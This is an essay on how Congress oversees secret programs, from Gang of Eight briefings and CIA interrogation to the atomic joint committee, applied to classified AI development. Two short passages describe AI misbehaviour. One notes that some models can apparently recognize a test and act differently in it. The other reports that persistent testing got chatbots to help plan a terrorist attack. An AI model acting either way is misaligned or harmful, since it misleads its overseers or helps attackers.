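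Development itself might come under the covert action rules in one way. The president must report any "significant undertaking" under a finding he has already approved, and in deciding what is significant he must consider whether the activity needs wider authority for "research, development, or operations". If the CIA built a model specifically to carry out an approved covert action, the White House could argue that the project belonged under that finding and tell only the Gang of Eight. That argument is plausible for a special-purpose tool but weak for a general model that many agencies would use.

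An intelligence agency could also build AI for its own analysts, with no covert action involved. If the project counts as an intelligence activity, the National Security Act would entitle the full intelligence committees to know about it. The U.S. Code (2015) specifies only that the term includes covert action and financial intelligence, so an agency could argue that research falls outside it. That argument would be hard to sustain, because Congress must specifically authorize intelligence funding and the committees would expect to find the project in the budget. A more realistic danger is that the agency would call the project a sensitive source or method and brief only four people.

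The NSA would face two sets of rules. As part of the Defense Department, it could run the work as a waived program, but section 119 does not exempt it from the duty to inform the intelligence committees, so the department could comply with section 119 and still violate that duty.

The rules for telling Congress apply less clearly to a civilian department's program. Under the executive order on classified information, the Secretary of Energy can create special access programs, but the Secretary of Commerce would need the president's authorization. Section 119 applies only to the Defense Department, and the nuclear weapons agency's rule would not cover Oak Ridge.

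Existing classified AI work shows how unclear it can be who in Congress would be told. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process determines which models count as "covered frontier models", a decision made by the NSA's director, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Testing an American company's model is not covert action, it is not obviously an intelligence activity even when the NSA does it, and nothing public suggests that it is a special access program.

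So members have had to ask for information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalized a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), the Senate minority leader asked that month for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models. Although Schumer belonged to the Gang of Eight, he did not automatically receive this information. It is unclear whether the administration held the briefing. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking about industry's influence on the framework, which was still unreleased.

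### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

On 4 October 2001 President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court warrants. Vice President Cheney hosted the first congressional briefing on 25 October for four members, the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The White House expanded the audience to the full Gang of Eight on 10 March 2004, after Justice Department lawyers had refused to approve part of the program. About fifteen members had attended at least one briefing by December 2005, when *The New York Times* revealed the program.

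Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on Senate Intelligence, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and sent Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he could not consult staff or counsel, felt unable to evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices as proof that he had sent it.

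Rockefeller released the letter after the *Times* story. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair at the time, said scornfully that a senator has real power over the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" was not part of it. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have tried to tell his committee or hold up the agency's money, and he did neither. But either would have meant a fight over a program he did not understand well enough to be sure the fight was justified. This seems to me the more serious problem with the arrangement, because it discouraged the member who had doubts from acting on them.

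The briefings were also legally questionable. In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service concluded that if the program was intelligence collection, limiting notice to the Gang of Eight appeared inconsistent with the law, which allowed such limited notice only for covert action. The administration relied instead on the "due regard" clause, and no court settled the question.

Alberto Gonzales, White House counsel in 2004, later testified that the congressional leaders at the March meeting had favored continuing the program. Three Democrats who were there, including Rockefeller, disputed this.

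### CIA detention and interrogation

The CIA's secret prisons were a covert action, so the Gang of Eight rule could properly have applied to them. In September 2002 the agency briefed the four intelligence committee leaders on its interrogation methods. Interrogators had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, a suspected al-Qaeda figure, the month before.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation program (summary published 9 December 2014) concluded that the agency had "actively avoided or impeded" congressional oversight. It found that Bob Graham, the committee's chair in 2002, asked for more information and got no reply, and that CIA officials remarked internally that he would soon be leaving the committee. Only the chair and vice chair had access to the program until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush acknowledged it publicly. By then the CIA had taken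 custody of 117 of the 119 detainees the study identified.

The CIA rejected much of this in a written reply dated June 2013 and released with the study. It denied impeding oversight or setting out to mislead Congress, but admitted mistakes in some of what it told the committee, including in 2007 testimony. Committee Republicans also disputed the study's conclusions in published views. The dates and the number of members are much less contested than the CIA's intent.

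Even the record of what members had been told was poor. In 2009 the CIA released a list of briefings that showed Graham attending four. Graham, who wrote down his daily activities in notebooks, checked them and found that three of the four had not taken place, and the agency accepted his correction. Nancy Pelosi, who had been the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, disagreed with the agency about whether officials had told her in 2002 that they were already using waterboarding.

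Like Rockefeller, Jane Harman, who succeeded Pelosi on the committee, put her concerns in writing. After a briefing in February 2003, she wrote to the CIA's general counsel to question the policy and urge the agency not to destroy its interrogation videotapes. The CIA destroyed them in November 2005.

The Senate committee reached its own judgment only after its staff had reviewed more than six million pages of records. The staff began work in 2009, and the committee approved the study in December 2012. Four people listening to a CIA presentation could not have done a comparable review.

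### Why members don't push harder

In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argued that Congress itself is mostly responsible for its weak oversight of intelligence.

Zegart argued that mastering intelligence work does little to help members at the next election, because the field has few organized interest groups and little that members can discuss with voters. A member on Armed Services, by contrast, can bring a contract home to the district and talk about it. She also argued that members build up less experience on the intelligence committees than on committees such as Armed Services, partly because the chambers have limited how long members may serve on them. Most arrive with little background in the subject and may be close to leaving by the time they know what to ask. The intelligence committees also have weak control over funding, she noted, because the Appropriations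 Committees decide it.

If Zegart is right, telling 40 members instead of four would help less than one might hope, because most of the 40 would lack the relevant background and have little reason to acquire it. Her evidence predates the current interest in AI, though, and AI does not fit her account of incentives especially well, because voters have opinions about it, companies lobby on it and senators of both parties now compete for the issue. Her point about expertise applies to AI most directly.

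### The case for telling only a few

The main argument for telling only a few members is that each additional person who knows a secret could leak it, and a leak during an operation could get someone killed. Leon Panetta, who became CIA director in 2009, said at his confirmation that where disclosure "would put lives at risk" it might be prudent to inform only the committees' leaders at first and agree with them on when to tell the other members. In 1991, Congress similarly described the Gang of Eight procedure as suitable for covert action of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life".

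Members do leak. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Intelligence Committee in 1987 after showing a reporter a draft report. But the risk of leaks should also limit access within the executive branch, and often it hasn't. The NSA cleared more than 3,000 people for the surveillance program over its life, while only a handful in Congress had access. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later identified himself as one of the newspaper's sources.

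Speed matters in an emergency, when a president may have only hours to act, but it is hard to see how it would matter for a program that takes years to build. The constitutional argument is stronger. Presidents of both parties have claimed that their power over foreign affairs and the military includes control of secrets, and Congress has partly accepted this by leaving room in the statute for a president who gives no advance notice. But Congress has its own constitutional power over money, which it cannot use sensibly on a program it does not know about.

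Defenders also say that the few members who are told can still act, by complaining to the president or refusing funds. That is true, but Rockefeller's case suggests that a lone member rarely will.

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee voted to let the committees, instead of the president, set the rules for limited briefings. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the Senate's milder version, which became law in October 2010. The president must now give written reasons for telling only the eight. He must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and describe it in general terms. The law requires him to record which members learned of the finding and when, which is sensible after the confusion over Graham's briefings.

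Every 180 days the president must either give both full committees access to the finding or explain in writing to the same eight people why restricting access is still essential. The law sets no limit on how many times he can renew the restriction.

None of these improvements applies to special access programs. Section 119 requires the Secretary to justify a waiver only once. It does not require a review after 180 days or a description for the other committee members. A secret Pentagon AI program would probably fall under Section 119.

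### Judging a test result alone

A larger audience does not guarantee a useful briefing. In September 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a legally required classified briefing. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt", according to *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. But the committee's senators had spent years working on defense and could tell that they were not getting an answer.

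It would be hard for a member of Congress to judge an AI model's abilities from a briefing. Suppose officials tell a senator that their new model tried to break into a simulated power company 50 times and failed every time. If each attempt were independent, a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time would still have about a one in five chance of failing all 50. An attacker who could run that model 100 times would have about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once. The senator would have to know to ask how many attempts the testers made and how many an enemy could make.

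She would also need to know the test conditions. A system that fails when given only a text prompt may succeed with hacking tools and more time, and a test with the company's safeguards on measures something different from a test without them. Some models can apparently recognize a test and behave differently in it. The officials briefing her might not have checked for that, and if they also ran the program, they would have an interest in a good result.

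Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* describes a May 2026 test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, of whether four leading chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the test. All four chatbots refused at first, but in less than 12 hours persistent testing got all of them to produce material that could help. An official who reported only the refusals would have misled Hassan without saying anything false. The companies said that they had since improved their safeguards.

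Hassan could ask for that test because the chatbots were public. A member who knew of a waived program could not send in the GAO until it had access, and could not show the results to a university researcher. Other senators might not know there was anything to check. Rockefeller's letter was about a program whose legality a good lawyer could have assessed. For an AI system, he would also have needed someone who had run such tests before.

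Live demonstrations are more vivid than scores, but they can mislead too. In April 2026 House members watched a demonstration of AI models with their safeguards removed, according to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, afterward called what he had seen "very scary". The demonstration persuaded him that such models were dangerous. A demonstration in which nothing went wrong might have persuaded him just as easily that they were safe, and he would have been no better able to check that conclusion.

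Committee staff got separate classified briefings from the two companies that month, which is closer to what a member would need. No statute prevents the Pentagon from admitting one technically trained aide for each of the 12 seats whose holders are entitled to know about a waived program, but none requires it. The members would have to ask, probably before the program started, while the 30-day wait still gave them leverage.

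## How did Congress oversee the atomic program, and what did that mean for safety?

During the Second World War, the few members of Congress who knew about the atomic bomb had no technically trained aides to help them judge it. From 1946 to 1977, one joint committee handled almost all atomic legislation, and several committees have shared the work since then. The three periods differ greatly in who could learn of a hazard and who could act on it.

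### Hiding the bomb from Congress

The Manhattan Project cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Army Corps of Engineers, which ran it, needed Congress to appropriate the money but did not want to explain what it was for. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came from the Corps' own budget and from a fund Patterson supervised called "Expediting Production". When the project needed more, Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told House appropriators in closed session that the large requests were for a secret project, which they described only in general terms.

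By early 1944 the sums were too large for this to work without help from the leaders of Congress. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history of the atomic program records two briefings. On 18 February Stimson, Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. On 10 June Stimson and Bush briefed the Senate party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, along with Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that funded the Army.

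Those seven then had to get the money through Congress without telling their colleagues what it was for. Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the secret sum at $800 million. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, later said that the leaders hid the money in appropriations bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. The secret nearly got out at least once. Rayburn told a historian that he had caught one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty, and that he took the reporter aside and told him a good American would not write the story.

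Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, came closest to investigating. In June 1943 his special committee on waste in defense spending began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford plant, which would make plutonium for bombs. According to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, an Energy Department history, Groves had Stimson ask Truman to drop the matter, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says the money going to "Expediting Production" had caught Truman's attention. At one point his committee decided to visit the Pasco site, but the War Department refused. Truman got a full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

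Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee that funded the Army, was harder to put off. By early 1945 the project employed about 120,000 people, and members were hearing from constituents about rumored waste and expensive housing. Engel had wanted to inspect the project a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. In February 1945 the War Department asked a different House subcommittee for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". Patterson told its members that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, but he declined to answer several other questions. They did not object.

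On 24 February, Engel told Patterson and Groves that he would demand an investigation unless he was told more about the project. The House was due to debate its funding four days later. Two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, urged Patterson to show Engel a rough breakdown of costs. Patterson told all three that he did not know the nature of the project. He then advised Stimson to give Engel the figures for land, housing and roads, and to let the leaders of Congress choose two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion" to see the main sites.

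In the end no senators went. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee toured Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, in May 1945: Engel, Taber, George Mahon, J. Buell Snyder and Clarence Cannon, the committee's chair. Engel was able to visit because he could obstruct a spending bill that had a deadline, a threat Truman's committee could not make.

None of this oversight dealt with safety. The discussion in Taber's office was about land, housing and roads, and Patterson's memo mentions no question about danger to workers or neighbors. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a Library of Congress history, describes the project as "self-regulating" because no outside agency checked it. The Corps passed on what its scientists then knew about radiation, and people at the sites had wide freedom in applying it. In 1945 Hanford released more radioactive iodine into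 the air than in all its later years combined. People living downwind found out in 1986, when the Energy Department made thousands of pages of old records public.

### One committee for the atom

After the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy, and committees immediately fought over the bill. The Truman administration's first proposal, drafted by the War Department, went to the House Military Affairs Committee. Some senators did not want to send it to their own Military Affairs Committee because this would suggest that atomic energy was useful only in war, so the Senate created a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It put the whole atomic enterprise, including the bomb plants, under a civilian agency with five commissioners, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC),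 and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the agency.

The standard study of the joint committee is *Government of the Atom*, by the lawyer Harold Green and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal (1963). They suspected that the wartime arrangement had inspired the committee because, by their account, the chairs of the House and Senate Appropriations and Military Affairs Committees had in effect acted as a joint committee. But none of the members Stimson briefed in 1944 chaired any of those committees. Still, Congress had certainly learned that a handful of members could keep an atomic secret on behalf of both chambers.

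The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes how the joint committee worked. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. Members did not have to give up seats on other committees to join, so few left. The chair was a senator until 1953 and then alternated between the chambers. The committee usually had about 20 staff members, at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

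All bills "relating primarily" to the AEC or to atomic energy had to go to the joint committee, which normally sent the same bill to both chambers. When the House and Senate versions differed, joint committee members negotiated the final text for both chambers. From fiscal year 1958 until the committee's end, only four of the annual AEC bills needed negotiation. Other members of Congress could reject the committee's bill but seldom had a competing one to consider.

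The law also required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work, told every other agency to supply atomic information on request, and allowed the committee to classify information it produced. Other committees did not have the same access. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years when he joined the joint committee in 1971. Until then he had not known how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were.

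Unlike the Gang of Eight, members of the joint committee had staff and technical experts, and they could write laws about what they had learned. But they too could tell almost nobody else about it.

### Overseer and partner

Green and Rosenthal found that the committee did not use its powers much at first. It became much more active in late 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and began pressing the AEC to expand faster than the agency wanted. One scholar credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals.

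The committee's influence came mostly from learning about decisions before the AEC made them. Beginning in 1951, Congress required the agency to submit some of its plans to the committee and wait before acting, for example 30 days before sharing secret atomic data with another country. Often the committee did not have to object formally, because the agency had already changed its plans in private discussions. Under the *Chadha* ruling, a committee could not veto such plans today, though Congress could still require the notice and the wait.

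Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958, resisted the committee's oversight. He also advised President Eisenhower and refused to tell the committee some of what they discussed. Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who led the committee for part of that time, fought him bitterly, and Strauss turned down a second term. At the confirmation hearings for his successor, John McCone, the committee got McCone's assurance that he agreed with its view of how the agency should work. McCone later sided with the committee even against the president's budget policy.

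That would be an impressive result for any committee, but it made the line between overseer and agency hard to see, and a committee that has helped make a decision has less reason to look for its flaws. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that members and commissioners had only "a shadowy and blurred understanding" of who was supposed to decide what. Symington was shocked by how much influence Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had with the committee's staff.

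### Did the joint committee neglect safety?

Green and Rosenthal thought the essence of the joint committee was its "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted the country to develop atomic energy, and most of their disputes with the AEC were over whether it was moving quickly enough. The law required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it, and the committee accepted that dual role for two decades.

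The committee's handling of accident insurance shows the problem. In 1957, at the committee's request, the AEC estimated that a severe reactor accident could, in the worst case, kill about 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would not cover anything close to that, so companies were reluctant to build reactors. The committee used the estimate to remove this obstacle through the Price-Anderson Act, passed that year and named after two of its members. The act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, about 8 percent of the worst-case property damage.

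Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran into the same attitude in the early 1970s. He wrote in a 1994 memoir that Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who had chaired the committee, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg was recalling a conversation from two decades earlier, and he is not a neutral witness because he lost his job soon after it. But the remark fits the committee's priorities at the time, which strongly favored a new type of reactor over more safety research on existing ones.

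The committee had a better record on safety than its harshest critics acknowledged. In 1957 it held long public hearings on radioactive fallout from bomb tests, and in 1959 it did the same on nuclear waste. Stanford Libraries' *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, which describes the committee's published hearings, lists health effects and waste management among their regular subjects.

The committee's best moment on safety came from its fight with Strauss. In 1956 a company wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The AEC's panel of safety experts warned that it did not know enough to be sure the design would be safe there. The AEC kept the panel's report from the public, offered it to the committee only in confidence, and issued a construction permit in August. In response, the committee used the 1957 law to make the panel permanent, require its reports on reactor licenses to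 be public, and require a public hearing before the AEC issued a license. The reactor, Fermi 1, was built anyway, and part of its fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

None of those safeguards applied to the AEC's own bomb plants. A private company that wanted a reactor needed a license, a safety review and a hearing. At Hanford, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, the South Carolina site that made plutonium and tritium for bombs, the AEC owned the plants, used contractors to run them and decided for itself whether they were safe enough. Offenhauer quotes an expert who observed that no military production reactor had the steel and concrete containment building that the law required at civilian power plants. The joint committee had authority over both kinds of reactor, but it pressed for outside review where private companies and the public were involved and let the AEC regulate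 its own weapons plants.

### How the committee lost its jurisdiction

The 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors, and by the early 1970s many Americans lived near one. Groups worried about reactor safety argued that the AEC could not both promote the industry and police it. Some members of the joint committee began to doubt its purpose, and some wanted to turn it into a general energy committee. The AEC also became less obedient to the committee. In 1973 its new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the staff without the committee's approval, and the members were too divided to stop her.

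Other committees took up atomic energy as the subject became less secret and more popular. In October 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee the job of reviewing civilian nuclear energy. The same month President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would regulate civilian reactors, and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department would take over the rest of the AEC's work, including the bomb plants. The joint committee had lost the agency it was created to oversee, and Holifield and Hosmer retired at the end of that year.

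In December 1976 Common Cause, an open-government group, published a study that called the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear power industry. In January 1977 House Democrats took away the committee's power to handle bills in the House. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-110* (1977) shows the remaining steps. The Senate voted to abolish the committee on 31 March, the House passed an amended bill on 5 August, the Senate accepted it that day, and President Carter signed the law on 20 September. By then the two chambers had divided the committee's main subjects among other committees.

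| Subject | House committee in 1977 | Senate committee in 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Regulation of civilian reactors | Interior and Insular Affairs | Environment and Public Works |
| Civilian research and development | Science and Technology | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Nuclear exports | International Relations | Foreign Relations; Governmental Affairs |

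The 1977 law transferred the joint committee's right to information to its successors. It required the Energy Secretary and the NRC to keep whichever committees had jurisdiction "fully and currently informed", and it gave the Pentagon and State Department a similar duty on national security matters. But each new committee received information only on its own part of the subject and had many other responsibilities, whereas the joint committee had worked only on atomic energy.

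### Senator Glenn and the auditors

The Armed Services and Appropriations Committees inherited oversight of the weapons plants. But John Glenn, a Democratic senator from Ohio and former astronaut, did the most to expose conditions there, working mainly through the Governmental Affairs Committee. That committee had jurisdiction over government organization and part of nuclear export policy, but no power over the weapons program's budget or authorizing law. Glenn later joined Armed Services too.

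In July 1980 Glenn began asking Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to examine health and safety at the plants. He and other members requested 21 such reports between 1979 and 1987, according to Offenhauer. The auditors repeatedly found that the Energy Department's safety staff was not independent enough. Safety repairs tended to lose out when they competed with production for the department's money. In a 1986 report, the auditors said the department needed review by an outside organization that did not depend on it for funding, and they had no strong preference between the NRC and a new panel.

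Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 through 1986, so Glenn did most of this as a member of the minority. His position was still much stronger than Engel's in 1945, because he had professional auditors with legal access to the department and could publish much of what they found. Leonard Weiss, who led his investigations, also had relevant training as an electrical engineer.

Glenn had a local reason to care, because the Energy Department's plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati, processed uranium for the weapons program. In late 1984 the department disclosed that excessive amounts of uranium dust had escaped through the plant's ventilation system over three months. Neighbors sued the company that ran the plant in January 1985, and Glenn opened an investigation. The hearings revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over about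 thirty years. The department could not account for another 337 tons of a uranium compound. Glenn then asked the auditors to look at other sites, and in 1986 they reported serious safety problems at nearly all they examined.

The Energy Department made some changes in response to this pressure. In 1985 Secretary John Herrington put its scattered health and safety offices under one new assistant secretary, much as the auditors had recommended in 1983. His own advisers had just told him that the department's work on safety, health and the environment was "a disgrace". At Savannah River, four reactors had been running since 1979 at power levels too high for their emergency cooling systems to handle in an accident. The department began to reduce the power in late 1986, under pressure from Glenn's committee and a National Academy of Sciences study.

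After the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, every committee that could claim jurisdiction over nuclear safety wanted to exercise it. A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee found that NRC and Energy Department officials had told their experts not to discuss Chernobyl with reporters or compare it with American reactors. The National Academy study, which Herrington had commissioned, concluded in October 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems.

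### The safety board of 1988

Democrats regained the Senate in January 1987, and Glenn became chair of Governmental Affairs. That April he introduced a bill to create an independent board of nuclear safety experts for the weapons plants. Rival bills in the House differed mostly in how much power the outside body would have. One would have put the plants under the NRC. Another, from Norman Dicks, a Washington Democrat, would have set up an agency whose head could suspend operations at any plant that did not reasonably protect the public. Dicks's bill went to both the Armed Services and the Energy and Commerce Committees.

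Environmental activists wanted the NRC to oversee the bomb reactors, but the NRC did not want the job. Its officials said that they lacked the resources, that bomb reactors differed from power reactors, and that they wanted to keep civilian and military uses of atomic energy separate. Herrington set up an advisory committee of outside experts, chose its members and had it report to him. Glenn, Dicks and other supporters of an outside body thought the committee was too weak because the department could ignore its advice.

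The strongest resistance was to giving the safety body power over production. Officials and lawmakers concerned with national security feared that a safety regulator would delay weapons or make them too expensive, which some called "unilateral disarmament". The argument was serious in 1987 because the Cold War was easing but not over, the reactors that made tritium for warheads were more than thirty years old, and nobody knew how many warheads the country would need. Defenders of the plants had also used this argument since the 1940s to put off safety spending.

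The Senate Armed Services Committee, which claimed "exclusive jurisdiction" over the weapons complex, had a large part in writing the final version. Its chair, Sam Nunn of Georgia, was willing to work with Glenn. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) traces its statute to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1989, which became law on 29 September 1988. The committee therefore put the board into a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass, but made it an adviser rather than a regulator.

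The board has five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. They can inspect plants, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and send formal recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must answer each one but may reject it. Under the statute, as OpenJurist's *Title 42* reproduces it, the board's reviews of a facility under construction may not "delay or prevent" the Secretary from building it. The original law did not cover warhead assembly plants, which Congress added in 1991.

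Glenn was not satisfied, and in July 1989 he introduced a Senate bill that would have changed the board's functions and put some Energy Department sites under the federal workplace safety agency, which still does not regulate the weapons plants. Offenhauer reports that the Energy Secretary accepted every formal recommendation during the board's first two decades. This is good evidence that a public adviser can be hard to ignore, but accepting advice is easier than carrying it out. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting the board's access to information and facilities, and Congress responded the next year by using the NDAA to strengthen the board's rights.

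John Conway, the board's first chair, had been staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. By the time he started in October 1989, the department had shut down all its major production facilities over safety problems. That June the FBI had raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for warheads, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Other hazards came out too late to influence the board's creation. Within days after the 1988 law passed, Glenn and a House subcommittee published an internal memo listing 30 serious reactor incidents at Savannah River, some from the 1950s and 1960s. It is unclear whether anyone had told the joint committee about them.

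### Comparing the three periods

Safety seems to have done best when several rival committees oversaw the program. Nobody in Congress asked about safety during the war. The joint committee asked about the safety of civilian reactors but mostly left the weapons plants alone. The auditors' reports, the Fernald hearings and the board all came when many committees had oversight.

Having several committees probably explains part of that. Glenn never sat on the joint committee. If it had still existed in 1985, he would have had to persuade its members to investigate plants they had supported for decades. Even Symington, with seats on Armed Services and Foreign Relations, could not find out where the weapons were until he joined the joint committee. The new arrangement also let a senator whose constituents lived near a uranium plant start an inquiry from a committee with a fairly weak claim to the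 subject. But having several committees was not enough by itself. They had shared jurisdiction for eight years before the Fernald investigation, and House and Senate Armed Services, which had the most authority over the plants, did not lead it.

Secrecy may matter more than the number of committees. The joint committee oversaw power reactors and weapons plants at the same time, with the same members and staff, but the power reactors got licenses, public hearings and stronger buildings. People who lived near a proposed power plant could hire a lawyer and object, while people near Hanford did not know what was in the air. The comparison is imperfect because the weapons plants also had an arms race to keep up with, so some of the neglect would probably have happened even if everything had been public.

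The years after 1977 are harder to interpret because so much else changed. Congress had passed strict environmental laws in the 1970s, and in 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, after environmental groups sued. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania power plant, and then Chernobyl frightened the public. The weapons program's reactors were wearing out, and the Cold War was ending, which made it easier to stop production for repairs. Any of these changes could have led to a safety board even if the joint committee had survived. A joint committee whose members doubted nuclear power might even have acted sooner than Glenn could, because it would already have had the information and could have written the law itself.

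The delay between a hazard and its discovery also makes the later committees look more effective than they were. Most of the uranium that had leaked from Fernald by 1985 leaked while the joint committee was in charge. Contamination builds up and becomes easier to find as it spreads to wells and rivers, so whoever oversaw the plants in the 1980s had a better chance of finding it. The later committees also did more of their work in public, which makes the joint committee look less active than it may have been in its closed sessions.

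## Does divided oversight weaken Congress's control of an agency?

The nuclear weapons plants became safer while several committees shared responsibility for them, but too much else changed in those years to tell from the atomic program whether dividing oversight helps Congress or weakens it. Political scientists have studied the question more generally, using models of how committees behave and data on many agencies. Oversight is fragmented when several committees watch one agency or program and none is responsible for the whole.

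Whether divided oversight weakens Congress's control depends partly on what Congress is trying to control. Extra committees might make it easier to find and fix an agency's faults but harder for Congress to set the agency's general direction when the president wants something else.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for Congress to watch an agency. In police-patrol oversight, a committee regularly checks the agency's work whether or not anyone has complained, for example by reading a laboratory's incident logs every quarter. In fire-alarm oversight, the committee waits for someone outside Congress, such as a company, a union or a local resident, to report a problem.

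Fire-alarm oversight, in which members respond to complaints, takes them much less effort because they can focus on problems that somebody already cares about. Congress can also make it easier for people to complain. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, cites the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and take comments on them. Affected groups therefore hear about a rule early enough to complain to Congress.

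The fire-alarm theory changed how scholars interpret a committee that holds few hearings. Some had blamed neglect, because oversight wins few votes and committees grow close to the agencies and industries they deal with. Under the theory, the committee may be quiet because nobody has complained, or because Congress wrote the agency's procedures well. Either neglect or the fire-alarm theory could explain a year without hearings, so the number of hearings doesn't show which is right. Feinstein points out that it is more useful to know whether agencies change their behavior after a hearing.

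Several committees should make fire alarms work better, since an outsider whom one chair ignores can try another. But the outsider has to know that something is wrong. A chipmaker can read a proposed export rule and object to it, but people living near a classified AI laboratory might not know what it does, and its employees could face prosecution for telling the wrong person. Congress would have to rely mostly on patrols to oversee a secret program. Patrols take staff, time and expertise, and each committee would prefer that another committee supply them.

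### Leaving the work to another committee

*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two committees that oversee one agency. Both committees want the agency to carry out a project cheaply. They can see the project's total cost but not how much of it was unavoidable, so the agency can blame waste on the difficulty of the job. Either committee can pay for an audit that may reveal the truth, and both committees learn the result. Each committee then uses its own rewards and punishments, such as public praise or an embarrassing hearing, to make the agency work harder.

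To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that an audit is certain to reveal the truth, that knowing the truth is worth 10 units to each committee, and that the committee doing the audit gains another 2 units from publicity. A committee will pay up to 12 for an audit, while the two committees together would gain 22. If the audit costs 15, neither committee will do it, even though their combined gain exceeds the cost. If it costs 8, one committee will find it worthwhile even without the other's help. If it costs 25, the audit isn't worth doing.

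The model therefore predicts too little oversight only when the cost of oversight is in the middle range. Judging a frontier AI model takes specialists whom few committees employ, so the cost of overseeing one could easily be in that range.

Even when an audit is cheap enough for one committee to pay for, the two committees still have to settle which will do it. In some of the model's outcomes, one committee reliably audits and the other doesn't, which wastes nothing. In another, each committee decides at random, so sometimes both audit and sometimes neither does.

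Gailmard shows that committees in this model can lose control of an agency simply because there are two of them, even though they agree about what it should do.

The agency also works less hard for two committees than for one when neither knows how difficult the job is. Even a single overseer in that position demands less effort than it would like, because generous rewards for hard work would let an agency with an easy job collect them by pretending the job was difficult. In Gailmard's model, two separate overseers make this reduction twice. If an audit reveals how difficult the job is, the reduction disappears and two committees get as much effort as one would, so good information matters more to divided overseers than to a single one.

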